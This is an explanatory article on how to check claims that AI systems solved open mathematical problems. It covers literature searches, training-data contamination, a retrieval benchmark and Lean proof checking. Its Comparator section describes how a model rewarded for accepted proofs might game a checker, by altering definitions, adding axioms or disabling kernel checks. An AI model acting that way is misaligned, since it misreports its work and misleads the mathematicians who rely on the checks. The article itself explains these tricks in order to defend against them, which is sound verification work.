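# How to check claims that an AI system has solved an open mathematical problem

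## What an announcement of a solved problem claims

Since late 2025, AI companies and mathematicians have announced hundreds of solutions to open mathematical problems, found by AI systems or with their help. Some early ones turned out to be old results, while some later ones, such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, are theorems that mathematicians had wanted for more than a century. Each announcement makes several claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

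### Conjectures, proofs and lists of open problems

A proof is an argument in which every step follows from axioms, definitions or results that have already been proved. A conjecture is a precise statement that someone has proposed as probably true but has not proved. If it is about all objects of some kind, a single counterexample, an object for which the statement fails, refutes it. The Jacobian conjecture, for example, was that a polynomial map from n-dimensional complex space to itself has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant, an expression in its derivatives, is a nonzero constant. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a three-dimensional map, found with the model Claude Fable 5, that meets this condition but sends different points to the same point, so it has no inverse. Others verified the counterexample by computer within a day, according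 to Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*.

Some counterexamples are harder to check. The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded linear operator on Hilbert space, the infinite-dimensional relative of Euclidean space, maps some closed subspace other than zero and the whole space into itself. A counterexample from December 2026 shows that the answer is no. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) explains that this operator is a limit of operators on finite-dimensional spaces of growing size. Showing that it has no such subspace takes a separate proof by contradiction.

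A single object cannot refute a conjecture about how fast a quantity grows. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured that among n points in the plane, at most $n^{1+o(1)}$ pairs lie exactly one unit apart, where $o(1)$ shrinks to zero as n grows. A disproof must give ever larger sets of n points with more than $n^{1+c}$ such pairs, where $c > 0$ is the same for every set.

An open problem is a precisely posed question with no known published answer. In practice, a problem is listed as open when whoever keeps the list doesn't know of an answer. Most AI claims concern problems listed on erdosproblems.com, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom started in early 2023. Erdős posed thousands of questions in papers and letters. Bloom collected a couple of hundred at first and nearly 1,000 by August 2025, choosing the most sensible version where Erdős had been ambiguous. Quanta Magazine's *Why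 the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that 111 problems on the site went from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and that some had already had solutions for years. The problems vary enormously in difficulty, and Erdős offered $10 or $25 for some and thousands of dollars for others.

Many of the recent announcements come with a proof in Lean. Lean is a proof assistant. It combines a formal language for definitions, statements and proofs with a small trusted program, the kernel, that checks whether each step of a proof follows. Its users maintain a shared library, Mathlib, which covers much of the undergraduate curriculum and a good deal of graduate material, and new formal proofs build on it. A Lean proof must include every step, "no matter how trivial", as Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* says, and for a long time this made formal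 proofs of research mathematics slow and rare. That changed in the summer of 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. In September Anthropic's agents formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and by November the company could do the same in 30 hours.

### How the claims grew

Computers were settling open questions decades before language models. The dates below are the ones that matter most for what follows.

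- 1996: William McCune's program EQP proved that every Robbins algebra is Boolean, a question open since the 1930s.
- October 2025: OpenAI researchers publicized Erdős solutions from GPT-5 that were already in the literature, and met with the backlash that eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recalls.
- 20 May 2026: an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture.
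- 1 August 2026: OpenAI published ten results from Astra, then unreleased, with a Lean proof for each.
- 6 October 2026: OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems.
- 20 November 2026: Alpöge, working with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on one line.
- 24 November 2026: OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, about paths along the edges of high-dimensional polyhedra, one of several results that the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* lists for that day.
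- 2 December 2026: Anthropic posted a five-page paper, with Claude as its named author, that settles the invariant subspace problem.

EQP belongs to a different tradition from the rest. Liu classes it with the brute-force searches, in which a deterministic program works faster than a person but proposes no new idea. The fastest progress is also very recent. In April 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* reported that no single AI result was a world-beating breakthrough. By late May, the Fields medallist Tim Gowers had written that if a human had submitted the unit distance paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* and he had been asked for a quick opinion, he would have recommended accepting it "without any hesitation".

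### Six claims in one sentence

Someone who announces that an AI solved an open problem is usually asserting all of the following:

1. The argument is correct.
2. It settles the problem as posed.
3. The solution is new.
4. The problem was hard, or important.
5. The machine did the work.
6. It did so at a stated cost and success rate.

Mathematicians are used to doubting whether a proof is correct. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, remarks that every mathematician with a public email address is familiar with the steady stream of supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. Specialists also make mistakes. In January 2013 Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced that every operator on Hilbert space has an invariant subspace, but a gap in the argument came to light within days and they withdrew the paper. Formal proof has changed the checking of correctness more than any other part of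 assessing a claim. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof within a day of its release. A readable account is taking longer. According to Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the number theorist Michael Rubinstein's working draft had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

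A proof can be correct but solve a related problem rather than the one announced. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars, by showing that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can develop a singularity in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported the result in those terms. Liu objects that the proof covers the equations with an added force term, a version that mathematicians expect to be much easier and find less interesting. This objection applies even if the proof is correct.

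The invariant subspace problem has two such neighbours. The first concerns Banach spaces, a wider class than Hilbert spaces. Per Enflo and Charles Read found operators without invariant subspaces on Banach spaces in the 1980s, so a Lean theorem about Banach spaces would have been correct but would have repeated a result some forty years old. The auditing site Go Check Yourself checked this first when it rebuilt Anthropic's proof, and *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) confirms that the formal statement is about Hilbert space. The other neighbour is an OpenAI result from October on hyperinvariant subspaces. A subspace is hyperinvariant for an operator if every operator that commutes with it maps the subspace into itself. Every hyperinvariant subspace is invariant because an operator commutes with itself, but an operator with no hyperinvariant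 subspaces may still have invariant ones, so OpenAI's theorem is weaker than the one Anthropic claimed.

An announcement can be wrong about novelty even when its mathematics is sound, as happened with two Erdős problems. On Christmas Day 2025 Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a GPT-5.2 proof of Erdős Problem 333, believing it was the first of its kind. A few hours later another user pointed to a 1977 paper in which Erdős had resolved the question. Problem 397, also announced as solved, had been a question in a 2012 Chinese team selection test.

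The only test of a problem's difficulty or importance is the opinion of people in the field. *About FrontierMath* explains that the research organization Epoch AI, which keeps a benchmark of open problems, sorts them into tiers of significance on that basis. Fame and age are poor substitutes. The Jacobian conjecture is famous, but experts mostly care about the two-dimensional case, which the counterexample leaves open. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture in July 2026, after more than fifty years of attempts. Noga Alon of Princeton told Howlett (2026), in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, that the problem was well known and had received considerable attention, and that the proof was surprisingly short. The short proof could mean that the problem was easier than its reputation suggested, or that the model found an approach everyone else had missed.

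The claim that a machine solved a problem can describe very different amounts of human involvement. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, then at UCLA, used ChatGPT to prove that an optimization method of Yurii Nesterov's converges, a question open for 42 years. The model kept producing wrong proofs, and Ryu checked them and fed the correct parts back. Proving a simplified version took about 12 hours over three days, and he then continued for a few more days. By contrast, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that OpenAI attributes most of its October 2026 results to a single prompt given to a single agent. The invariant subspace result is somewhere between these two. According to its closing note, an internal Claude model obtained the proof on 14 November, and Anthropic's researchers then read it, confirmed it and worked with Claude on the writing.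 The paper acknowledges that on 5 November, during the attempt, Claude had read the construction from OpenAI's hyperinvariant result.

Companies tend to state the cost of their results but leave out the failures. OpenAI said each of the ten August results cost under $2,000. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, observed that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution.

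### What OpenAI released in October 2026

The release of 6 October is the largest single set of AI claims so far, and it shows how much the claims can vary within one announcement. Its 722 papers list "OpenAI" as the author and name no people. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reviewed the contents four days later. It reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems, roughly 234, and to have solved special cases of another 27%. The claimed results are counterexamples for 78 problems and mostly general proofs or disproofs for the rest. The problems span most broad areas of mathematics, and 90 of them are among the 500 open problems that AI systems ranked as most important.

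Leech and colleagues found a complete Lean certificate for 42% of the problems. Quanta Magazine reports that about a third of the results have formal proofs. The figures may differ because one source counted problems and the other counted papers. For the rest, readers at first had to rely on OpenAI's own checking, and the company withdrew three of the proofs within days.

OpenAI has only partly disclosed how the results were produced. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, which Leech and colleagues convert, very roughly, into $100 to $1,000. Only ten of the proofs come with the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning. At least one result is a large exception to the average. A 199-page paper in the release proves that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, a big step towards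 the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2. OpenAI says that this result did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take that to mean that it used far more than three hours of compute.

### Why people who accept the same theorem still disagree

An August 2026 essay by Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, shows where the disagreement comes from. It gives a template, rather than a single conjecture, for the claim that AI can do research mathematics: soon, some AI tools will manage some research-level tasks in some fields, at some expense, under some degree of human supervision, with some worthwhile success rate and to some standard of correctness and quality. The claim is neither true nor false until someone specifies the date and each "some".

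Two mathematicians can accept every proof in the October release that has survived scrutiny and still describe the release differently. One fills in the template with an unreleased model, questions that other people had already posed precisely, and results on 372 of about 4,000 problems attempted, some of them covering only special cases. This description is true and fairly modest, and it is compatible with AI being of little use for developing theories or deciding which questions are worth asking. The other notes that OpenAI intends to release the model, that the average result cost less than a month's rent, that the model had no help beyond one prompt for most results, and that the successes span most of mathematics. This description is also true, and someone who plans a career or a research budget around it will plan differently. The two mathematicians disagree about which parameters matter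 and how much each will change in the next year.

Tao distinguishes only coarsely between weak and strong forms of the claim. If even the weak forms were false, mathematicians could carry on as before, but if the strongest are true, they will find it very hard to keep their present habits, especially valuing solved problems for their own sake. The October results put the weak forms beyond serious dispute. They do much less to establish which of the strong forms are true because, as Tao complains, most of the evidence does not come from controlled conditions. Companies announce successes and not failures, and in the spring Tao described "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Companies also often don't disclose how many attempts were made, how much human scaffolding and compute were used, or how much of the solution was already in the literature.

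Five of the six claims have a placeholder in the template: expense, supervision, success rate, kind of task and standard of correctness. Novelty has none, unless "research-level" is taken to imply it. A system that reproduces a proof from 1977 can do well on the other five, by producing a correct proof cheaply and without human help, but it has not advanced mathematics.

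## Searching the literature for an earlier solution

One earlier paper, thesis or blog post containing a solution is enough to refute a claim of novelty, and checking the proof won't reveal whether such a source exists. If it does, the result is a rediscovery, whether the system looked the solution up or worked it out again. Other people had already published every solution in the first widely publicized batch of AI solutions to Erdős problems.

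### The GPT-5 announcement of October 2025

In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, came across Problem #339 on erdosproblems.com. Suppose every sufficiently large integer is a sum of at most r elements of a set A of whole numbers. The problem is whether the sums of exactly r distinct elements of A must make up a non-vanishing fraction of the integers. Sawhney thought this looked too approachable to still be open. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, he would once have searched Google until he found a reference. This time he gave the problem to ChatGPT, which named a paper that solved it.

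Sawhney then contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had recently gone on leave to work for OpenAI, and together they did the same for every problem the site listed as open. They describe the work in a section of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025). In each prompt they gave GPT-5 a link to the problem's page or a screenshot, and told it to look online for a full or partial answer even though the site called the problem open. They ran many queries in parallel and used GPT-5 to filter the replies. GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems and noteworthy partial results on ten others. Sawhney and Sellke saw no invented references, though GPT-5 sometimes overstated partial progress. They also obtained one new result, settling Problem #848 by combining an idea from GPT-5 with suggestions from three commenters on the site.

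According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Sellke said in a public post that GPT-5 had identified ten problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, then wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that all of them had been open for decades. Other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim, according to The Decoder. Sellke had accurately described how a website listed the problems, but Weil claimed that no one had solved them before.

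Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found papers he hadn't known about, and "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wrote "This is embarrassing." *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) reports that the original post then disappeared and that OpenAI staff who had amplified it apologized. Bloom also called GPT-5's ability to search the literature "useful and impressive enough" without the exaggeration. The ten solutions were good evidence of that ability, but not that GPT-5 could have proved any of the ten statements itself.

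### Why earlier solutions go unnoticed

Erdős's problems and their solutions are scattered over decades of papers. Problem #339 appears in a 100-page paper by Erdős and Ronald Graham that lists many other problems. About 700 papers cite this one, and any of them might contain the answer. As a graduate student, Sawhney spent time on Problem #490 and described it to friends as a beautiful problem before he found that a 1976 paper titled "On a problem of P. Erdős" had solved it.

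Sometimes the solution is in a paper about something else. Problem #1043 is whether a certain region of the plane, defined by a polynomial, always has a shadow of length at most 2 on some straight line. Christian Pommerenke answered it in 1961 in a brief comment between two theorems, after doing most of the work in an earlier paper in German. Even the reviewer who summarized the 1961 paper for mathematics' main review database missed the comment.

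Problem #1089 has a similar history. Let $g_d(n)$ be the smallest number such that any $g_d(n)$ points in d-dimensional space determine at least n different distances. In the plane $g_2(3)=6$, because the five corners of a regular pentagon have only two distances between them but any six points have at least three. Erdős asked how $g_d(n)$ grows when n is fixed and the dimension d increases, and in particular whether $g_d(n)/d^{n-1}$ approaches a limit. The question is easier to look up in another form: how many points can a set contain if it determines at most s distances, where $s=n-1$? Specialists call these s-distance sets, and they have bounds in both directions:

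$$\binom{d+1}{s}+1\;\le\; g_d(n)\;\le\;\binom{d+s}{s}+1.$$

The lower bound comes from the points in $d+1$ dimensions that have exactly $s$ coordinates equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. These points lie in a $d$-dimensional slice and determine at most $s$ distinct distances. Both bounds grow like $d^s/s!$, so the limit exists and equals $1/(n-1)!$.

Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia, which runs on Gemini Deep Think, produced this argument in December 2025. A January 2026 copy of the site's entry, *Problem #1089*, still shows only older, weaker results. Feng, Trinh and colleagues eventually found that Bannai and Bannai had settled the question in a remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing that Erdős had asked it (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026).

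Problem #397, the one from a 2012 Chinese selection test, had an answer outside the research literature altogether. Write $B(m)$ for the central binomial coefficient $\binom{2m}{m}$. The problem asks whether only finitely many products of such numbers equal a product of different ones. *Problem #397*, another copied entry, gives the identity that a user named Somani obtained from ChatGPT. For every $a\ge 2$, with $c=8a^2+8a+1$,

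$$B(a)\,B(2a+2)\,B(c)=B(a+1)\,B(2a)\,B(c+1),$$

so there are infinitely many solutions. A reader can check it in a few lines. Going from $B(n)$ to $B(n+1)$ multiplies the value by $2(2n+1)/(n+1)$, and the choice of c makes $2c+1=(4a+1)(4a+3)$ and $c+1=2(2a+1)^2$, after which everything cancels. Aletheia had found the same identity some weeks earlier. Only later did anyone notice that the problem was a variant of one set to choose China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Few people looking for the answer to a research question would think of going through old selection tests.

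Both answers are easy by research standards, which helps explain why they went unnoticed. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that most Erdős problems have no broader implications, and that a solution to an obscure one is rarely worth submitting to a journal and rarely cited. Feng and colleagues say that, in their experience, people's results very rarely duplicate the literature in this way. They suspect that AI results on Erdős problems do so often because the solutions are too simple to attract attention when a person finds them. An answer can even predate the question, as when Marshall Hall published a counterexample to Problem #707 in 1947, decades before Erdős posed it.

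### How to carry out a search

Feng and colleagues found the literature search harder than checking the proofs. The order below puts the cheap steps first.

1. Restate the problem in the vocabulary of other fields. Problem #515 concerns integrals of $|f(z)|^{-\lambda}$ along a path, where f is an entire function, one that is smooth on the whole complex plane. The 1984 paper that settles it is about subharmonic functions, whose value at the centre of a circle is at most their average on it, and mentions neither Erdős nor the problem. The link is that $\log|f(z)|$ is subharmonic. Site numbers don't help with older papers, because Bloom assigned them decades later.

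2. Follow citations in both directions, starting from the paper that posed the problem and from the papers closest to the proposed solution. Aletheia's solution to #1089 cites a 1983 paper on s-distance sets whose title ends in "II". Part I is the 1981 paper with the answer.

3. Look for stronger theorems that imply the statement. Problem #750 asks for a graph that needs infinitely many colours although every m of its vertices include nearly m/2 with no edges between them. GPT-5 located a 1982 theorem about graphs in which every m vertices include nearly m that split into two halves with no edges inside either half. It then noted that the larger half does what Erdős wanted, at least for part of the problem. A search for the exact wording would have missed this.

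4. Search again with the proof in hand, this time for its main construction or lemma, and look at neighbouring problems on the same list. Aletheia's answer to one part of Problem #935 looked new until Wouter van Doorn pointed out that Problem #367 asks almost the same question and that he had posted the same construction there.

5. Ask specialists, and allow them time. Aletheia's tally of new solutions once stood at nine. It fell to four as the team worked through the literature, consulted outside experts and then published, and none of the nine dropped out because of a mathematical error. On Problem #728 a forum user known as KoishiChan did the literature search, as *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) acknowledges.

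6. Find the date of the first public solution, and count informal places. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes an argument that van Doorn posted as a comment on a problem's page and that Tao first doubted and then accepted. It was public from that day. Adam Sheffer had covered most of Problem #659 in a 2014 blog post. In First Proof, a February 2026 test built from unpublished results, one question turned out to have a partial proof on an archived copy of the website of Martin Hairer, the Fields medallist who had set it.

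The date in the last step matters for credit and for judging how a model found its answer. A model can't have learned from training anything published after its training data ends. Private records are a weaker basis for priority. Google DeepMind's logs show that Aletheia solved #397 before the public announcement of the ChatGPT solution, but the team gave up any claim to priority.

### What a failed search is worth

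If a search finds an earlier solution, anyone can read it, but a failed search shows only that particular people, with particular tools, found nothing where they looked. No one can search unpublished notes, and a search engine can't return a book that nobody has scanned. A first search often misses even sources that are online. Sawhney and Sellke had GPT-5 search the literature for every problem listed as open in October 2025, and it missed published solutions to #333 and #591 that Aletheia found in December. Feng and colleagues therefore describe their novelty labels as an upper bound, and they find it plausible that people had already discovered all the solutions still counted as new.

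A failed search is still evidence, and its weight depends on the problem. Let p be the probability, before anyone looks, that an earlier solution exists, and let s be the probability that the search would find it if it did. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that an earlier solution exists is

$$\frac{p(1-s)}{1-ps}.$$

For an obscure Erdős problem that a model has just solved, the probability p that an earlier solution exists might be around 70%, since nine of the 13 problems that Aletheia answered correctly already had published solutions. If a search would find four out of five existing solutions (an assumption, since nobody has measured it), finding nothing lowers the probability only to about 32%. For a famous question that specialists have followed for decades, p might be 5%, and the same search result lowers it to about 1%.

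A problem doesn't belong in the second group just because it is old. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem* reports Tao's caveat that nobody has seriously studied many of the easier Erdős problems, so a problem may have been on a list for fifty years with little work done on it. Tao and Bloom have also begun to post failed literature searches on the site. Bubeck and colleagues call these reports a "soft certificate" that a solution is unlikely to be in print. Several such reports are weaker evidence than they seem if they all come from models that search the same indexed papers.

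### From copied proofs to new ideas

A search may find a proof of the same theorem or only a paper that used a similar method. The main concern then is contamination, meaning how much of a solution was already in the model's training data or search results.

The clearest case of a copied proof comes from Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, in the collection by Bubeck and colleagues. They asked GPT-5 how many parity checks are needed for a type of error-correcting code built from the edges of a graph with n vertices. The code has to exclude every clique, a set of vertices that are all joined to one another. After several wrong arguments, GPT-5 gave an elegant proof that at least n/2 checks are needed, rounded down. Guruswami and Gopalan found a matching construction themselves and thought they had the exact answer to a question they had been curious about for years. Then they learned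 that Noga Alon had published the answer nearly three years before, and that GPT-5's proof was the same as his. When they started over and asked GPT-5 Pro the question, it named Alon's paper.

Feng and colleagues call this danger "subconscious plagiarism" and think #1089 is a very likely example. Aletheia never opened the 1981 paper while it worked on the problem, but its log contains many mentions of the sequel.

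An identical proof does not by itself prove copying. Aletheia's construction for #935 was the same as van Doorn's, but van Doorn posted his after the model's training data ended, and the log has no record of Aletheia visiting the page. A proof that differs from the published one is evidence against copying. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI gave GPT-5 the first version of a paper on gradient descent, a standard optimization method, and asked it to widen the range of step sizes that the main theorem allowed. The paper's second version, which GPT-5 didn't have, had raised the upper limit from 1/L to 1.75/L, where L measures how sharply the function curves. GPT-5 reached 1.5/L with a quite different proof, and its log contained no web searches.

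Most AI results on Erdős problems lie between copying and invention. Aletheia's solution to Problem #652 follows almost immediately from a published theorem about points and curves. Kevin Barreto, who helped obtain GPT-5.2 Pro's solutions to Problems #205, #401, #728 and #729, stresses that the solutions closely follow earlier human arguments. For Problem #1051, on whether a certain infinite sum is irrational, Feng and colleagues found no earlier argument that directly inspired Aletheia's, although it uses a classical criterion of Kurt Mahler's.

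Problem #1196 is harder to classify. In Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*, Tao says that everyone who had worked on it began with the same standard sequence of moves. ChatGPT instead used a formula that was well known in related areas but that nobody had thought to apply to this type of question. One could call that recombination, since the formula was old, or a new idea, since the specialists had missed it. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture raises the same difficulty. Its construction uses number fields and a Golod–Shafarevich argument, both established tools of algebraic number theory, but Liu reports that many mathematicians rate it so highly because the method is new.

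Experts disagree about cases like these partly because they know different things. A step that a specialist has seen many times can look new to someone from a neighboring field. Tim Gowers notes in the OpenAI collection that he may find a problem difficult only because he doesn't know the tricks of its area, and that a model that can use them may solve it easily. Mathematicians also have no agreed measure of how different two proofs are. Nearly all human mathematics recombines known techniques too, so arguments over whether a model "merely" recombined them are often about how much credit recombination deserves.

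Checkers also have to guess which sources a model drew on. A log shows which pages the model opened while it worked, but not what it had learned in training, and companies rarely let outsiders search the training data. Some possible sources are also unpublished. Liu notes that after OpenAI published its ten results in August 2026, researchers in the field raised the possibility that key ideas had come from their own unpublished work. If so, a search of published papers would have missed them, and the results would have looked more original than they were.

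### The OpenFrontiers experiment

Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *OpenFrontiers*, tested how much retrieval can contribute by giving seven agents the same 40 research problems with and without web access. Solutions to all the problems had appeared during 2026. An agent had three hours and one attempt at each problem, and it had to submit a Lean proof that two independent checkers accepted. The researchers removed anything from the problem file that gave away the problem's status.

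The test had three versions. In the closed-book version, the agent could use Lean and Python but couldn't look anything up. The second version added a search tool restricted to material that was public before 6 January 2026, a week before the first of the solutions appeared. In the third, the agent had access to the live web, where complete Lean proofs for 34 of the 40 problems were available to download.

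Left to themselves, several of the agents gave up within minutes, so the researchers also ran a version in which they kept resuming the session until the agent succeeded, stalled or ran out of time. These are the results with the extra pushing:

| Agent | Closed-book, all 40 problems | Closed-book, after exclusions | Live web, all 40 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 7 | 4 of 15 | 27 |
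| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 | 3 of 30 | 24 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3 | 3 of 33 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3 | 1 of 5 | 15 |
| GPT-6-luna | 2 | 2 of 15 | 16 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 0 of 16 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 0 of 19 | 2 |

The gap between the closed-book and live-web scores comes almost entirely from agents finding the answer online. Agents with live web access solved problems 181 times, and in 167 of those cases the agent had fetched a page with a known solution. For example, a Google DeepMind agent had already solved Erdős Problem #152, and a Lean proof had been public since April. None of the 28 attempts without the live web solved it, but 11 of the 14 attempts with it did. In all 11, the agent had first opened the problem's page or its forum thread, which links to the proof.

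For the "after exclusions" column, Yao and colleagues apply a rule that other tests could usefully copy. For each agent, they drop every problem whose solution was public by that agent's training-data cutoff. They also drop every problem whose key mathematics came from an earlier or sibling model of the same company, regardless of date. They reason that the agent has in effect seen such a solution, because the company holds the proof before anyone else does and may train on it. The rule matters most for OpenAI's agents, since OpenAI models had produced the key mathematics for 21 of the 40 solutions.

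The rule is cautious, because nobody outside a company knows whether a given proof was used in training. GPT-6.1-sol solved four of its 15 eligible problems but only three of the 25 excluded ones. If it had been reciting OpenAI's own proofs, one would expect it to do better on the excluded problems. Those problems were probably harder, so excluding them also made the test easier. Three problems that people had solved with short constructions account for 44 of the 53 successes without access to the live web.

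The experiment provides much less evidence about first discovery. These 40 problems were chosen because they have solutions, and each already had a precise formal statement that had been checked, whereas a system working on an open problem may be looking for a proof that doesn't exist. A good closed-book score would therefore not predict the success rate on open problems. A poor score doesn't suggest that the original solutions came from retrieval either. AI systems produced 27 of the 40 solutions, but some of those systems were internal models that were not among the seven agents, and none were limited to one three-hour attempt as in this test.

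The results with the restricted search tool are more direct evidence about novelty. If older papers had contained the answers, access to those papers should have raised the scores, but it raised them in only two of the 14 runs, by one or two problems, and lowered them in three. This is mild evidence that the 2026 solutions weren't already in print, though it depends on the agents' ability to recognize an old theorem stated in unfamiliar terms. While preparing the benchmark, Yao and colleagues removed one problem from an earlier version of the collection because its answer was already in the literature.

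## What a machine-checked proof settles and what it leaves open

A literature search can show that a result is old, but not that a new argument is correct. Checking a long proof used to take years of reading. In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is a sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the repaired one runs to more than 500 pages. Quanta Magazine reports that a formal version passed a computer check in November 2026. A check like this removes nearly all doubt that a formal statement follows from the axioms. Most of the remaining doubt is about whether the formal statement means the same as the original problem.

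### How Lean checks a proof

Lean treats a statement as a type, in the programmer's sense of the word, and a proof as an object of that type, called a proof term. To prove "if A and B, then B and A", one writes a function that takes a pair of proofs, one of A and one of B, and returns them in the opposite order:

```lean
theorem swap (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A :=
  fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The kernel confirms that the term after `:=` has the type written before it. Few people write such terms by hand. They write tactics, which are commands such as "simplify this" or "argue by induction", and other parts of Lean turn the tactics into a proof term. Tactics can have bugs, and a model can use them badly, but the kernel usually rejects the term that results from a mistake. So nobody has to read the 17 million lines behind the Riemann hypothesis to know that they prove it.

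The kernel also accepts anything that a project declares as an axiom, so a reader needs to know which axioms a theorem rests on. The reference manual for Lean names three standard ones:

- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other.
- `Quot.sound` lets equivalent objects count as the same object, as people do with 1/2 and 2/4.
- `Classical.choice` picks an element from any nonempty collection. Together with the other two, it gives the usual proof by contradiction.

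The Lean command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem uses, including those it inherits from earlier results. Lean's three standard axioms, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, are part of ordinary mathematics. If `sorryAx` is on the list, the proof has a gap, because `sorry` is a placeholder that Lean accepts, with a warning, in place of a proof. `Lean.trustCompiler` means that compiled code did part of the calculation and the kernel did not check the result. The tick marks that Lean's editor puts beside a proved theorem are weaker evidence than this list, because they appear even if an earlier result that the theorem uses is incomplete.

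### A conjecture in four lines

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is a sum of two primes. In Lean it can look like this:

```lean
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ)
    (h : 2 < n) (he : Even n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime q ∧ p + q = n := by
  sorry
```

The first line names the theorem and introduces an arbitrary natural number n. In Lean the natural numbers start at 0. The second line gives the hypotheses, that n is greater than 2 and that n is even, and ends with a colon that separates them from the conclusion. The third line states the conclusion, that there are prime natural numbers p and q that add up to n. The words `:= by` introduce the proof, and `sorry` stands in for it here.

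If someone leaves out `(h : 2 < n)`, the statement still compiles and still looks like Goldbach's conjecture, but it is false, because 0 is even and no two primes add up to 0. An AI system could refute it in a line or two, and the kernel would rightly accept the refutation. Lean's conventions can cause similar errors. Every function in Lean must return a value for every input, so on the natural numbers 2 − 3 is 0, and dividing by zero also gives 0. Contradictory hypotheses are another problem, since anything follows from them.

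Some conjectures are even shorter. In a list of open conjectures from the American Institute of Mathematics, the claim that the Euler–Mascheroni constant is irrational consists of two names from Mathlib, one for "irrational" and one for the constant. A reader has little to check beyond those two definitions.

### Proofs from an untrusted source

The manual distinguishes honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit the system to get a false proof accepted. It treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. This precaution is sensible even if no one intends to cheat, because a model rewarded for getting proofs accepted may find ways to do so without proving anything.

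For such cases the manual recommends Comparator, a checker from the organization that develops Lean. Someone trustworthy first writes the statement in a separate file, called the challenge. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, which should keep the code from affecting anything else. It exports the result so that it can be checked outside the sandbox.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses Comparator to score AI attempts at open problems and describes the tricks Comparator has to block. A submission might prove a theorem that only resembles the challenge, so Comparator requires the identical statement. It might also keep the wording but change a definition. If every number above 1 counted as prime, for example, Goldbach's conjecture would be trivial, because n = 2 + (n − 2). Comparator therefore also requires every definition behind the statement to match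 the trusted copy. It allows only axioms on an approved list, normally the standard three. Finally, it replays the whole proof through the kernel instead of relying on the submitter's build, because Lean files can run arbitrary programs while they compile and one of Lean's options turns off kernel checking.

A user of Comparator still has to trust Lean's logic, the kernel's code, Comparator itself and the sandbox. The last remaining assumption the manual lists is that the challenge file contains no human error, since Comparator cannot check whether the challenge matches what its writer meant.

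### Soundness bugs in 2026

A soundness bug is an error in the kernel that lets it accept a proof of a contradiction, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction. Lean's documentation for Comparator describes an option that adds a second, independently written kernel called nanoda, so that a false proof passes only if both kernels accept it.

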